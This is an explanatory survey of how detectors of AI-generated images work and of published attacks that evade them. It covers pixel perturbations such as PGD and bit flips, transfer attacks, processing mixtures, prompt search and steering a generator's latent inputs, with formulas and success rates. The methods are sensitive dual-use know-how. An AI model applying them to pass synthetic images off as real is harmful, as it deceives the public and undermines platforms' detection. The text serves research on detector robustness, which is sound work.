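# Evading detectors of AI-generated images: altering the finished image, steering the generator, and the defences tested

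## How do detectors recognise AI-generated images, and what counts as evading one?

A detector of AI-generated images is a program that scores how likely an image is to have come from a generator, a model that produces images, usually from random noise and a text prompt. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector labels any image that scores above it "AI-generated". Evading the detector means getting a generated image to score below the threshold, so that it passes as real.

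*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) gives an early example of evasion. A 17-year-old had invented a congressional candidate called Andrew Walz, given him a face from a website that displays images generated by StyleGAN2, and obtained a verified Twitter account in his name. One of the best detectors at the time scored the portrait as 87% fake. Carlini and Farid then changed the portrait's pixels by amounts too small to see, and the same detector scored it as 99% real.

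People are poor at telling AI-generated images from real ones. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 answers to an online quiz and found an overall success rate of 62%. Practice may help with faces. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an Australian study in which people were trained to spot synthetic faces, and some reached near-perfect accuracy. But the social network X publishes roughly 3,000 images a second, according to a figure cited in *AI-generated Image Detection*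 (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), and checking that many requires software, because trained staff could not keep up.

### How a generator makes an image

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, dominated image generation until diffusion models overtook them. A GAN consists of two neural networks that are trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores whether an image came from the training photographs or from the generator. Each round of training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two groups better, and adjusts the generator to make that separation harder. After training, the generator alone produces an image in a single pass. The generator has therefore been trained to fool a kind of detector, though not the one later used to check its images.

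Most text-to-image systems, including Stable Diffusion and Flux, now use another design, the latent diffusion model, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that nobody can see, and earlier diffusion models used computation on all of it. To reduce that computation, Rombach and colleagues put an autoencoder around the diffusion model. Its encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. In the face generator that Du, Bao and colleagues (2026) used for their experiments in *TIGA*, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers and its latent holds 12,288.

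Training works on these latents. The developer encodes a real image, adds a random amount of noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy latent $z_t$, and has a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimate the noise from the noisy latent, the step number $t$ and the caption $y$. Training minimises the average of

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y)\|^2,$$

the squared gap between the true noise and the estimate. A network that can estimate noise can also remove it, and generation consists of doing this over and over:

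1. The program fills a latent with pure random noise.
2. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which feed into the denoising network at every step.
3. The network estimates the noise in the latent, and the program removes some of it. This step repeats, 50 times in Du and colleagues' set-up, until a clean latent remains.
4. The decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in one pass.

An attacker can intervene at any of these stages. Someone who runs the generator on their own machine can change the prompt, the starting noise, the latent between two denoising steps and the weights of the networks, and anyone can change the finished pixels.

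Attacks that change a finished image are constrained differently from attacks that change how the image is made. In an input perturbation, the attacker starts from an existing image $x$ and searches for a small change $\delta$ such that $x + \delta$ passes as real. Because the original is available for comparison, researchers can cap the change with a perturbation budget. Du and colleagues' comparisons, for instance, allowed each colour value to move by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. In generator-side manipulation, the attacker changes the prompt, noise, sampling steps or weights so that the image is already evasive when it leaves the decoder. There need be no original to stay close to, so every pixel may differ from what the generator would otherwise have produced. The picture must still look realistic and show what the attacker wanted, which researchers check with separate measures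 of image quality.

### What detectors pick up

Detectors rely on traces that image generators leave and cameras do not. Watermarks, which a generator's operator embeds on purpose, are a separate technique. Four families of detector use different traces.

Convolutional classifiers detect local artifacts. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, each responding to a pattern in a patch of pixels, and learns from labelled real and synthetic images which patterns distinguish the two. The detector in the Walz test, by Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues, is a classifier of this kind. According to Carlini and Farid, it was trained on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single GAN. It also recognised images from ten generators that were not used in its training. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) interprets this as a sign that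 synthetic images share low-level statistics.

Frequency methods express an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and classify it by the strengths of those waves. They work because a generator enlarges a small internal grid into a full-size picture, which can leave a faint regular pattern. The pattern is hard to see in the pixels but shows up as a grid in the frequency spectrum. The classifier can be very simple. Guo and colleagues tested a detector that converts the image to greyscale, applies a discrete cosine transform and feeds the resulting numbers to a logistic regression. The trace is stronger in some generators than in others. In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024) quote accuracies for one such method of 97.7% on GAN images and 73% on diffusion images.

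A third approach uses features from a large pretrained model, most often CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs to match pictures with captions. The detector UnivCLIP leaves CLIP unchanged and trains one linear layer on the features it extracts from each image. It is less clear which trace this approach detects than it is for the other families. *DGS-Net* (2025) cites a finding that CLIP succeeds here by matching similar concepts, not by distinguishing real images from fake ones. Abdullah and colleagues raise a related concern that the real and synthetic images in the original UnivCLIP experiments differed in content and quality. If all the real images were cars and all the fakes were faces, for example, a classifier could score perfectly by recognising cars. When Abdullah and colleagues matched content and quality, CLIP's raw features no longer separated the two groups cleanly,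 although the trained linear layer still caught 93.9% of Stable Diffusion images.

Reconstruction-error methods use the generator's own machinery. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, explain the version called AEROBLADE, which passes an image $x$ through the encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ of a latent diffusion model and measures how far the result is from the original:

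$$\Delta(x) = d\big(x, D(E(x))\big).$$

The distance $d$ is usually LPIPS, which compares images by neural-network features instead of pixel by pixel. An image produced by this decoder started as a latent the autoencoder represents well, so passing it through the autoencoder again changes it little. A photograph contains detail that the autoencoder may not be able to represent, so the same process distorts it. A low error therefore suggests that the image is synthetic. Plain backgrounds can bias the error. A refinement called HFI corrects for this by subtracting the error of a blurred copy, which leaves the part due to fine detail. DIRE, another method in this family, runs the image through the whole process of adding and removing noise. According to *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026), it then trains a classifier on the differences.

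AEROBLADE and HFI need no training, but they need the right autoencoder. In Demchenko and colleagues' tests, the autoencoder from Flux was reliable only for images from Flux. Defenders therefore try several autoencoders and keep the lowest error.

No family of detectors performs best on every set of images, even when nobody is trying to evade detection. When training and test images came from the same source, Guo and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 95.8% for UnivCLIP and 81.5% for the frequency method. When the sources differed, accuracy across their three trained detectors was on average 29% lower, and UnivCLIP's fell from 99% to 58% in one pairing. Abdullah and colleagues tested detectors on images from 16 versions of Stable Diffusion customised by internet users. The frequency method lost the least recall, about 20% on average, compared with 38% to 54% for three convolutional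 detectors.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Recall is the share of AI-generated images that a detector catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of real images that it wrongly labels AI-generated. Lowering the detector's threshold for labelling an image AI-generated raises both.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Attacks can push the AUC well below 0.5, which means the fakes tend to score as more real than the photographs. Demchenko and colleagues use AUC because training-free reconstruction methods have no preset threshold and their scores shift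 from one dataset to the next.

An AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a platform has to pick one, which is hard because synthetic images are rare. Suppose 1% of a million images are synthetic, and the detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 synthetic images but also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 real ones, so only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged images are synthetic.

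A false-alarm rate of 5% is a realistic assumption. On unaltered images, Guo and colleagues found that UnivCLIP flagged between 1% and 9% of real pictures, depending on the dataset, and the frequency method between 6% and 30%. Carlini and Farid set their own threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but called that rate high given how few images in circulation were synthetic. A rate of 0.1% would reduce the same platform's false alarms to 990, but it requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall. A higher threshold also helps the attacker, because a synthetic image then needs a smaller change in its score to pass.

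### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of evasion depends heavily on the attacker's access to the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, which show how to change each pixel to lower the score fastest. In a query attack, they can only submit images and read the results. Some detectors return a score and others only a label. A score is much more useful because it shows whether a small change helped even when the label stays the same. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets no results from the target, so they build the attack against a surrogate detector they fully control and hope it also works on the target.

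Papers usually call any attacker with less than full access "black-box", so the term covers attackers with different capabilities. Guo and colleagues use it for attackers who send queries, Carlini and Farid for one who trains a surrogate, and Abdullah and colleagues for one with neither queries nor access to the detector. Du and colleagues give their attacker both queries and surrogates.

Reconstruction-error methods do not fit the scheme because, as Demchenko and colleagues point out, the autoencoder is more or less the detector. Anyone who made an image with an openly available generator already has that generator's autoencoder, so keeping the detector secret hides only which other autoencoders the defender has added.

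### Counting successes

Papers on evasion report percentages that look alike but measure different things. In an invented example, a detector catches 800 of 1,000 synthetic images. An attack on all 1,000 images makes 480 of those 800 pass as real, but the detector now catches 40 of the 200 it had missed, so its total falls to 360.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
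| Recall after the attack | 360 / 1,000 | 36% | Carlini and Farid, at a fixed 5% false-alarm rate |
| Share of caught images flipped to "real" | 480 / 800 | 60% | Du and colleagues, for the detectors they target |
| Relative loss of recall | (80 − 36) / 80 | 55% | Abdullah and colleagues, for customised generators |
| Share of all fakes passed | 640 / 1,000 | 64% | Guo and colleagues, as the false-negative rate |

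All four numbers describe the same attack on the same detector. Comparing 60% in one paper with 64% in another therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger, even if the images, detectors and budgets are the same.

The share of all fakes passed is the easiest of these to misread, since it includes images the detector would have missed without the attack. Du and colleagues tested five detectors, all trained on other kinds of synthetic image, on synthetic faces that had not been attacked. DIRE passed 90.6% of the faces as real, a convolutional classifier passed 77.9%, and PGC, the strictest of the five, passed 4.3%. An attack with a 95% pass rate against DIRE would therefore have raised the rate by less than five percentage points, while the same result against PGC would mean that the attack had defeated a working detector.

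## How can small changes to a finished image fool a detector?

A detector computes its score from the colour values of an image, and each value has a small influence on the result. An attack on a finished image slightly changes a very large number of those values, each in the direction that lowers the score. Together, these changes can bring the score below the threshold for labelling the image AI-generated, while the image looks the same to a person.

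### Searching for the change

Let $f(x)$ be the detector's score for image $x$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $p$ selects the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of values changed. Most of the attacks below use an $L_\infty$ budget, often 8/255.

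Small changes $\delta_i$ to an image's colour values move the detector's score by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where the gradient $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the score to colour value $i$. If an $L_\infty$ budget limits each change to $\epsilon$, the attacker lowers the score most by moving every value by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its gradient. This lowers the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this sum can be large even when every term is tiny. Random noise of the same size moves the score much less, because its terms have random signs and mostly cancel. If all the values had equal influence, the attacker's change would move the score about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times as far as typical random noise.

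In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested DIRE, the reconstruction-based detector, on altered images. With random noise added at a budget of 8/255, DIRE stayed about 85% accurate on the set containing Flux images. A change of the same size that followed the gradient cut its accuracy to nearly zero.

The gradient is only a good guide close to the current image, so attackers take many small steps and recompute it each time. Moving repeatedly against the gradient is called gradient descent. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a correction that keeps the result within the budget:

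1. Add a small random change to the image, within the budget.
2. Run the detector on the changed image and compute the gradient of its score, which gives one number per colour value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Return any value that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection, written $\Pi_\epsilon$.
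5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, each round computes

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta^{(t)} - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta f(x+\delta^{(t)})\big)\Big).$$

The random start in step 1 can make the attack much more successful. In *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) compared PGD with an attack that differs only in starting from the unaltered image. With full access to the detectors, PGD succeeded 93.1% of the time on average, and the attack without a random start 66.2%. They found that many of the gradients on the weaker attack's images were close to zero, a problem known as gradient masking, which left it with little information about how to change the image. A detector tested only with the weaker attack would therefore look more robust than it is.

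### The first pixel attacks and how small they were

Carlini and Farid ran five attacks in 2020. Four changed the pixels of finished images, and one changed the internal input of a GAN. Their main target was the convolutional detector by Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues. They randomly sampled 10,000 fakes from the images Wang's group had released and worked at 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

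Their first attack turned the problem around and looked for the smallest change that would get an image past the threshold. A hard threshold is awkward for gradient descent, so they minimised a sum instead:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2 + c\, f(x+\delta).$$

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to lowering the detector's score relative to limiting distortion. If $c$ is too small, the detector still catches the image, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary, so the attack searches for a value in between for each image. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an $L_2$ change of 0.02 cut the detector's recall to 50%, and a change of 0.1 cut it to 0.1%.

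These changes were too small to be of any practical use. An $L_2$ change of 0.1 spread evenly over 150,528 values moves each one by

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.00026.$$

One grey level, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, is 1/255, or about 0.0039. An $L_2$ change of 0.1 spread evenly across the image moves each value by about one fifteenth of a grey level, so saving the file rounds it back to its original value. Concentrating the change wouldn't help much, since it would move only about 650 values by one full level. Carlini and Farid found that saving the attacked image as a PNG, a format that normally loses nothing, undid the attack.

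They therefore switched to changes of exactly one level, which they describe as flipping a pixel's lowest-order bit. The program first finds an attack that changes no value by more than 1/255. It then restores the pixels that changed least, leaves them fixed and repeats the attack on the rest, until it can't shrink the set any further. Changing 1% of the pixels, about 500 of 50,176, made half of the fakes pass as real. Changing 2% let 71.3% through, 4% let 89.7% through, and under 11% was enough for nearly all. The altered images still passed as real after being saved as PNGs, and even as JPEGs.

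The same approach fooled a detector by Joel Frank and colleagues, which relies on frequency traces. Flipping the lowest bit in half the pixels cut the detector's recall from 99% to 0% on images from ProGAN, an early GAN.

Getting real photographs misclassified as fake was harder. Flipping the label on half of them took changes to just under 7% of pixels, compared with 1% for the fakes.

These attacks require a separate computation for each image, though it takes under a tenth of a second. To avoid this step, Carlini and Farid also built a universal patch, a single 24-by-24-pixel square of visible noise that covers about 1% of the picture. They optimised it on 5,000 images and then pasted it onto the 10,000 test fakes, a separate set. The detector's AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.085. Although the patch is small, anyone looking at the picture would notice it.

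The attacks so far need the detector's gradients, but Carlini and Farid's transfer attack does not. They trained a surrogate detector on ProGAN images, using a smaller network and a simpler training procedure than the target detector's. The surrogate performed worse than the target, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.96. One-level changes to the images cut the surrogate's AUC to 0.003, and the same altered images cut the target's to 0.22. Carlini and Farid called this the weakest of their attacks but also the most realistic. They think it works because classifiers trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between the two classes, so an image pushed across one boundary often crosses the other too.

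Small changes can fool classifiers of all kinds, but this detector was unusually vulnerable. Carlini and Farid compared it with a network of the same architecture trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. An $L_2$ change of 0.02 halved the detector's hits, while reducing the ImageNet classifier to chance performance took a change over 16 times larger. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the gap at roughly 10 times.

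The researchers looked for a cause by averaging the changes that fooled the detector across 2,000 StyleGAN images. The average showed a regular pattern aligned with a grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks, the block size JPEG compression uses. They suspected a JPEG artifact in the detector's training data but had not confirmed it. If the real and synthetic training images had different compression histories, for example, the detector could have learned to detect faint block edges, and an attacker would only need to imitate those.

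### Attacks aimed at the traces themselves

A change that exploits a quirk of one detector may not fool another. Later researchers therefore targeted the traces that many detectors rely on, hoping that their attacks would work against more of them.

Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*, attacked detectors by reducing known statistical differences between photographs and GAN images. Some GANs rarely produce fully saturated or underexposed areas. GAN images also tend to have too much energy at high frequencies and regular peaks in the spectrum. The attack, StatAttack, counters each difference with an ordinary kind of image degradation. Changes in exposure widen the range of brightness, blur removes excess high frequencies, and noise covers the regular peaks. StatAttack optimises all three together and can vary the exposure and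 blur across the image.

StatAttack also has a different objective. Instead of only pushing each image across the threshold, it tries to make a batch of fakes resemble a batch of real photographs inside the surrogate detector. It measures the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of the two batches after a feature map $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \Big\| \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(x_i^{\text{fake}}) - \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \phi(x_j^{\text{real}}) \Big\|^2.$$

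The idea is that detectors place the boundary between real and generated images differently, but all of them should classify an image as real if it lies in the middle of the real ones.

Hou and colleagues tested this on four sets of faces and six detectors. With StyleGAN2 faces and a surrogate built on ResNet, PGD fooled a second convolutional detector 28% of the time and StatAttack fooled it 57% of the time. Against a frequency-based detector, attacks made with the same surrogate succeeded much less often, at 1.5% for PGD and 17% for StatAttack. When the degradations were tested one at a time, noise did best against one of the convolutional detectors (39%) but worst against the frequency-based one (3%), where exposure reached 11%. The comparison with PGD is not quite even, because PGD had to keep all its changes within 8/255, while StatAttack applies its limit only to the noise, and its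 exposure and blur can change pixels by more.

Diao and colleagues kept the perturbation within 8/255 and used frequency differently, after finding that different detectors depend on different parts of the spectrum. At each step, their attack, FPBA, converts the image into frequencies, scales every frequency by a random factor, converts it back and computes the gradient on the result. It averages the gradients from several such copies and adds the ordinary pixel gradient to get a direction that should work on detectors sensitive to different frequencies. To vary the surrogate further, they attached several small extra classifiers to it, which takes much less computation than training several whole detectors.

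Across the main tests, FPBA succeeded 99.6% of the time with full access to the detector and 50.5% of the time when transferred to unseen detectors, compared with about 42% for PGD in transfer. The transfer figure understates the danger from fakes because it also counts attempts to make real photographs look fake, which rarely transfer. In one test with Stable Diffusion images, the attack got 85% of fakes past an unseen convolutional detector but made it label only 3% of real photographs as fake. Against an unseen vision transformer, a network that compares patches across the whole image, 29% of fakes passed and no real photographs were labelled fake.

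Although FPBA is a frequency-based attack, it did slightly worse than plain PGD against frequency-based detectors. Diao and colleagues attribute this to those detectors using only a few frequencies, so that a surrogate working on pixels reveals little about which ones matter. FPBA also succeeded only 17% of the time against a detector built on CLIP features.

The next attack, R²BA, is a query attack that doesn't need a surrogate. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Take Fake as Real*, combined four kinds of processing that photographs often go through anyway: blur, JPEG compression, noise and a spot of light. Eight numbers, such as the compression strength and the position of the spot, describe each mixture. R²BA searches for a good mixture using only the detector's scores. It starts with a group of random mixtures and submits an image for each. It then shifts each mixture partly towards its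 own best version so far and partly towards the best in the group, with some randomness to keep the search from settling too early. When some of the images pass as real, it keeps the one closest to the original.

The attacker has to search for a mixture of edits because no fixed recipe works everywhere. In a preliminary test, Xie and colleagues found that adding noise got 12% of GAN images past one detector but 1% past another, while JPEG compression got none past the first and 23% past the second. Stronger processing doesn't reliably work better, since a badly degraded image can score as more fake. On one set of diffusion images, random mixtures fooled three detectors 18% of the time on average, compared with 97% for optimised mixtures. The optimised mixtures averaged 91% and 88% on the other two sets. Against one of the detectors, the search took between 119 and 167 queries per image on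 average. It also got every test image past a commercial detection service.

The drawback is that R²BA changes the image more visibly. Xie and colleagues measured structural similarity, a scale on which 1 means that two images are identical, and R²BA averaged between 0.72 and 0.77. FPBA's images averaged 0.94 in Diao and colleagues' tests, though on different pictures. R²BA's images are meant to look like photographs that were compressed or taken in poor light, and a viewer who has never seen the original has nothing to compare them with. After another round of JPEG compression, R²BA's average success rate was still between 65% and 80%.

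*StealthDiffusion* (Zhou, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) passes the finished image through a generator. It first makes a small PGD change against a surrogate detector. It then encodes the image into Stable Diffusion's latent space, adds a little noise, removes it, and adjusts the latent until the decoded image fools the surrogate. Although the method uses a generator, it still attacks a finished image, which can come from any source.

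Stable Diffusion's decoder makes this harder because it leaves its own traces. When Zhou and colleagues ran real photographs through the ordinary autoencoder with no other changes, their four detectors labelled between 8% and 21% of the results as fake. They then added connections that carry detail straight from the encoder to the decoder, and trained them so that the fine noise in the output had the same spectrum as in real photographs. With these connections, the detectors labelled between 3% and 11% as fake.

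They tested the full method on 800 images from eight generators. Attacks built on one surrogate fooled three other detectors 77%, 73% and 63% of the time, compared with 51%, 55% and 39% for PGD. Against the first of those detectors, the initial PGD change alone succeeded 47% of the time. Adding the modified decoder raised this to 67%, and adding the latent search instead raised it to 75%. A CLIP-based detector was again harder to fool, with success rates between 19% and 61% depending on the surrogate.

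### Why reconstruction-based detectors fall together

An attacker can also target training-free reconstruction-error methods by computing gradients through their autoencoder and distance measure, as two studies from 2026 did. There had been some reason to hope that these methods would resist such attacks, because they have no trained classifier for an attacker to differentiate.

Jiang and colleagues tested DIRE, AEROBLADE and a third method called LaRE², which adds noise to an image's latent and uses the diffusion network's errors in estimating that noise. They prepared each method for four generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux, for a total of 12 detectors. Each test set had 5,000 real and 5,000 synthetic images. Computing a gradient for DIRE normally takes a lot of memory, because DIRE runs the image through many diffusion steps and the result of every step has to be stored.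 Jiang and colleagues instead recomputed these results while working backwards, so memory use did not grow with the number of steps.

Attacks with full access to the detectors and a change limit of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all 12 to nearly 0%. AEROBLADE kept about 20% accuracy when the limit was only 1/255, while DIRE's accuracy collapsed almost immediately.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by the weakness of the signal. A reconstruction error is what remains after subtracting two nearly identical images, so it is small to begin with. They measured how far an attack moves the detector's features $\phi$ relative to their original size:

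$$\rho(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}.$$

For DIRE, an invisible change to the picture altered the reconstruction error by about 90% of its original value on average. AEROBLADE has a further weakness that helps forgers, because passing a fake as real means raising the error, which has no upper limit. Making a photograph look fake is more constrained, since it means lowering an error that is already small and can't go below zero.

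In Jiang and colleagues' transfer tests, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52% when the attacker knew neither the target detector's method nor its training data. They report that the detectors were putting every image into one class, which gives 50% on a balanced test set, so these figures do not mean that half of the fakes got through. The class depends on the detector. When given pure noise, AEROBLADE labelled all of it real, and a version of DIRE trained on one of the generators labelled all of it fake.

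Someone trying to evade detection would get every attacked fake past the detector in the first case and none in the second. Ordinary photographs would be unaffected because nobody has attacked them. The experiment altered the real images too, so an accuracy of 50% shows that the attack destroyed the signal, but doesn't show how many fakes would pass.

Demchenko and colleagues altered only the fakes, which is closer to what a forger would do. They tested AEROBLADE, HFI and the newer RDD on 100 photographs and 300 synthetic images from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. RDD extends HFI by also comparing an image's reconstruction error with that of a rotated copy, because rotation makes a generated image harder to reconstruct but has little effect on a photograph.

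They tried two objectives, using the encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ of a single autoencoder. The first pushes the latent of the altered image as far as possible from the original latent:

$$\max_\delta \|E(x) - E(x+\delta)\|_2.$$

The second raises the reconstruction error directly:

$$\max_\delta \; \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x+\delta,\; D(E(x+\delta))\big).$$

Neither formula contains a detector. Demchenko and colleagues made each set of attacked images once and tested all three detectors on the same images. Detection generally became unreliable, with an AUC of 0.5 or less, at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, though RDD withstood slightly larger budgets than the others. The second objective was more effective but changed the images more visibly.

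The attacks carry over easily between AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD because all three detectors start from the reconstruction error, though they process it differently. An attacker who raises that error moves all three scores in the same direction without knowing which detector is in use. The attacks also transferred between autoencoders, so checking several and keeping the lowest error gives a defender only limited protection. Demchenko and colleagues caution that their attacks may not work on conventional classifiers, which don't depend on this error. They also expect less success with images from proprietary generators, whose autoencoders the attacker can't obtain.

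One of their side experiments went against the trend by testing a second score, which is part of the full version of RDD but which they had left out of the main tests. The score is based on how well the diffusion network can denoise the image's latent. On 100 unaltered Midjourney images it was close to useless, with an AUC near 0.5, but it improved as the attack grew stronger because the altered images moved away from anything the network had learned to denoise. Including it made the full detector considerably more robust against the first objective, but helped much less against the second. Neither attack was designed to keep this score low, so the experiment doesn't show how it would perform against an adaptive attacker.

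## How can an unchanged generator be steered towards images that pass as real?

A forger usually needs a convincing image, but rarely a particular one. Carlini and Farid made this point about Andrew Walz, an invented candidate whose Twitter account could have used any number of photorealistic portraits. An attacker with that freedom can look for inputs that make a generator produce an image that evades detectors, instead of editing a finished one.

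The attacks in this section change the prompt, the numbers the generator starts from, or the latent between two denoising steps, while the generator's weights stay the same. Someone using a hosted service can usually change only the prompt.

### Choosing the words

A detector's score depends partly on what a picture shows, which the prompt determines. *Human vs. AI* (2024) reports that images made from long, detailed prompts were detected significantly better than images made from short ones. It suggests that complicated prompts take the generator further from its training images, which leads to more artifacts.

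*Fooling the Watchers* (Hao and Ying, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this dependence. The attacker writes prompts for portraits, submits the unedited images to a detector, and reads the scores. The faces must have normal proportions and natural expressions, and the scene must be physically plausible, so the attacker can't succeed by generating nonsense.

Hao and Ying describe two ways in which a prompt's wording can lower a detector's score. One is to ask for dazzling light, which changes how brightness is distributed over the whole picture, much as R²BA does by adding light spots after generation. A commercial detector gave their example, a concert scene with such lighting, a 24.3% probability of being AI-generated. They illustrate the effect with single images and don't report success rates with and without the lighting words, so its size is unknown.

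Hao and Ying's other method uses texture and targets a detector called PatchCraft. PatchCraft cuts an image into patches, separates the heavily textured ones from the smooth ones, and compares how neighbouring pixels relate in the two groups. Generators imitate smooth areas well but have more trouble with the irregular detail of hair, skin or foliage. Hao and Ying's prompts ask for a person surrounded by a page of clear text. PatchCraft then takes its textured patches from the printed letters, which have abrupt edges, and its smooth ones from the blank paper, so the face has little effect on the result.

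Finding such wording by hand is slow, so Hao and Ying automated the search. They arranged possible phrases in a tree with branches for the person (age, gender, skin tone), for style (lighting, texture) and for extra requirements such as well-defined facial features. In each round, a program walks down the tree, picks phrases, joins them into a prompt, generates an image and gets the detector's score. Where the tree offers alternatives, the program draws one at random, with weights

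$$Q(v,v') + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(v)}{N(v,v')}}.$$

The first term is higher if the detector rated earlier images made with option $v'$ as real. The second term gives a bonus to options that the search has rarely tried. In it, $N(v)$ is the number of times the search has reached the branching point $v$, and $N(v,v')$ is the number of times it chose $v'$ there. Drawing an option at random, instead of always taking the one with the highest weight, keeps the search from settling on one kind of prompt too soon.

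The method won a competition run by Tencent, in which contestants had to get portraits past the company's own detector using prompts alone. Its results against PatchCraft depended heavily on the generator. 225 of 400 images from FLUX-dev, an openly available version of Flux, passed as real, compared with 5 of 200 from wanx2.0, a hosted generator from Alibaba.

It is hard to tell how much of the FLUX result comes from the search. Hao and Ying read the rise in passing images, from 51 in the first hundred rounds to 59 in the last hundred, as improvement, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. More than half of the images passed in the first hundred rounds, when the search had learned little. The phrases in the tree may already have been evasive, or PatchCraft may miss many FLUX images whatever the prompt. Hao and Ying don't report a run with plain prompts, which would have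 separated these explanations.

They suspect that PatchCraft is weak on newer generators because it was trained largely on GAN images, mostly at a low resolution. That would explain the FLUX result, but not why PatchCraft detected nearly all of wanx2.0's images, since they consider wanx2.0 the more advanced generator. The competition win is better evidence that wording matters, because the organisers chose the target and banned editing, but it covers only portraits and one detector.

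### Changing what the generator starts from

An attacker has only rough control over the image through a text prompt, but much finer control through the generator's numerical inputs. If the attacker also has the detector's gradients, they can compute how to change those inputs to evade detection.

Carlini and Farid did this with StyleGAN in 2020. In their description, the generator $g$ takes two inputs. One, $z$, sets high-level attributes of a face, such as pose, gender and hair length. The other, $w$, sets low-level ones, such as freckles. They looked for a single low-level input $\tilde w$ that would make every face pass, whatever its high-level attributes:

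$$\min_{\tilde w}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(g(z,\tilde w))\big].$$

Here $f$ is the detector's score and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random faces. The search starts from a random $\tilde w$. At each step it draws a new $z$, generates the face, and follows the gradient of the score back through the detector and the generator to $\tilde w$. Because the face changes at every step, $\tilde w$ can't be fitted to the peculiarities of any one face.

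The attack reduced the detector's AUC on StyleGAN images from 0.99 to 0.17, so the fakes usually scored as more real than the photographs. Once the attacker has $\tilde w$, generating each new evasive face takes no more computation than generating an ordinary one. Carlini and Farid's universal patch had the same advantage, but the patch was visible.

The objective doesn't limit how far the image may change. Judging by the pairs they show, Carlini and Farid describe the altered faces as nearly indistinguishable from the originals and equally photorealistic, but they didn't measure the difference. Because every altered face uses the same $\tilde w$, a detector trained on a collection of them might learn to recognise what they share.

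In *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched separately for each face instead of using a shared input. They took small gradient steps on StyleGAN's latent, on the random noise that enters the generator at each stage, or on both. Their two convolutional detectors, trained on StyleGAN faces, caught 97% and 93% of unaltered fakes but none after the attack. Most images needed only one or two steps to pass as real.

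StyleGAN builds a face from coarse to fine, and in one experiment Li and colleagues altered the noise at only one of eight levels at a time. Changes at the three coarsest levels could alter a person's gender, beard or haircut, yet the detectors still caught between 85% and 99% of the faces. When the changes were at the three finest levels, which affect colour and texture, the detectors caught at most 1%. The detectors evidently relied on fine texture, and who was in the picture largely didn't affect the result. This may be why Carlini and Farid's low-level input was enough.

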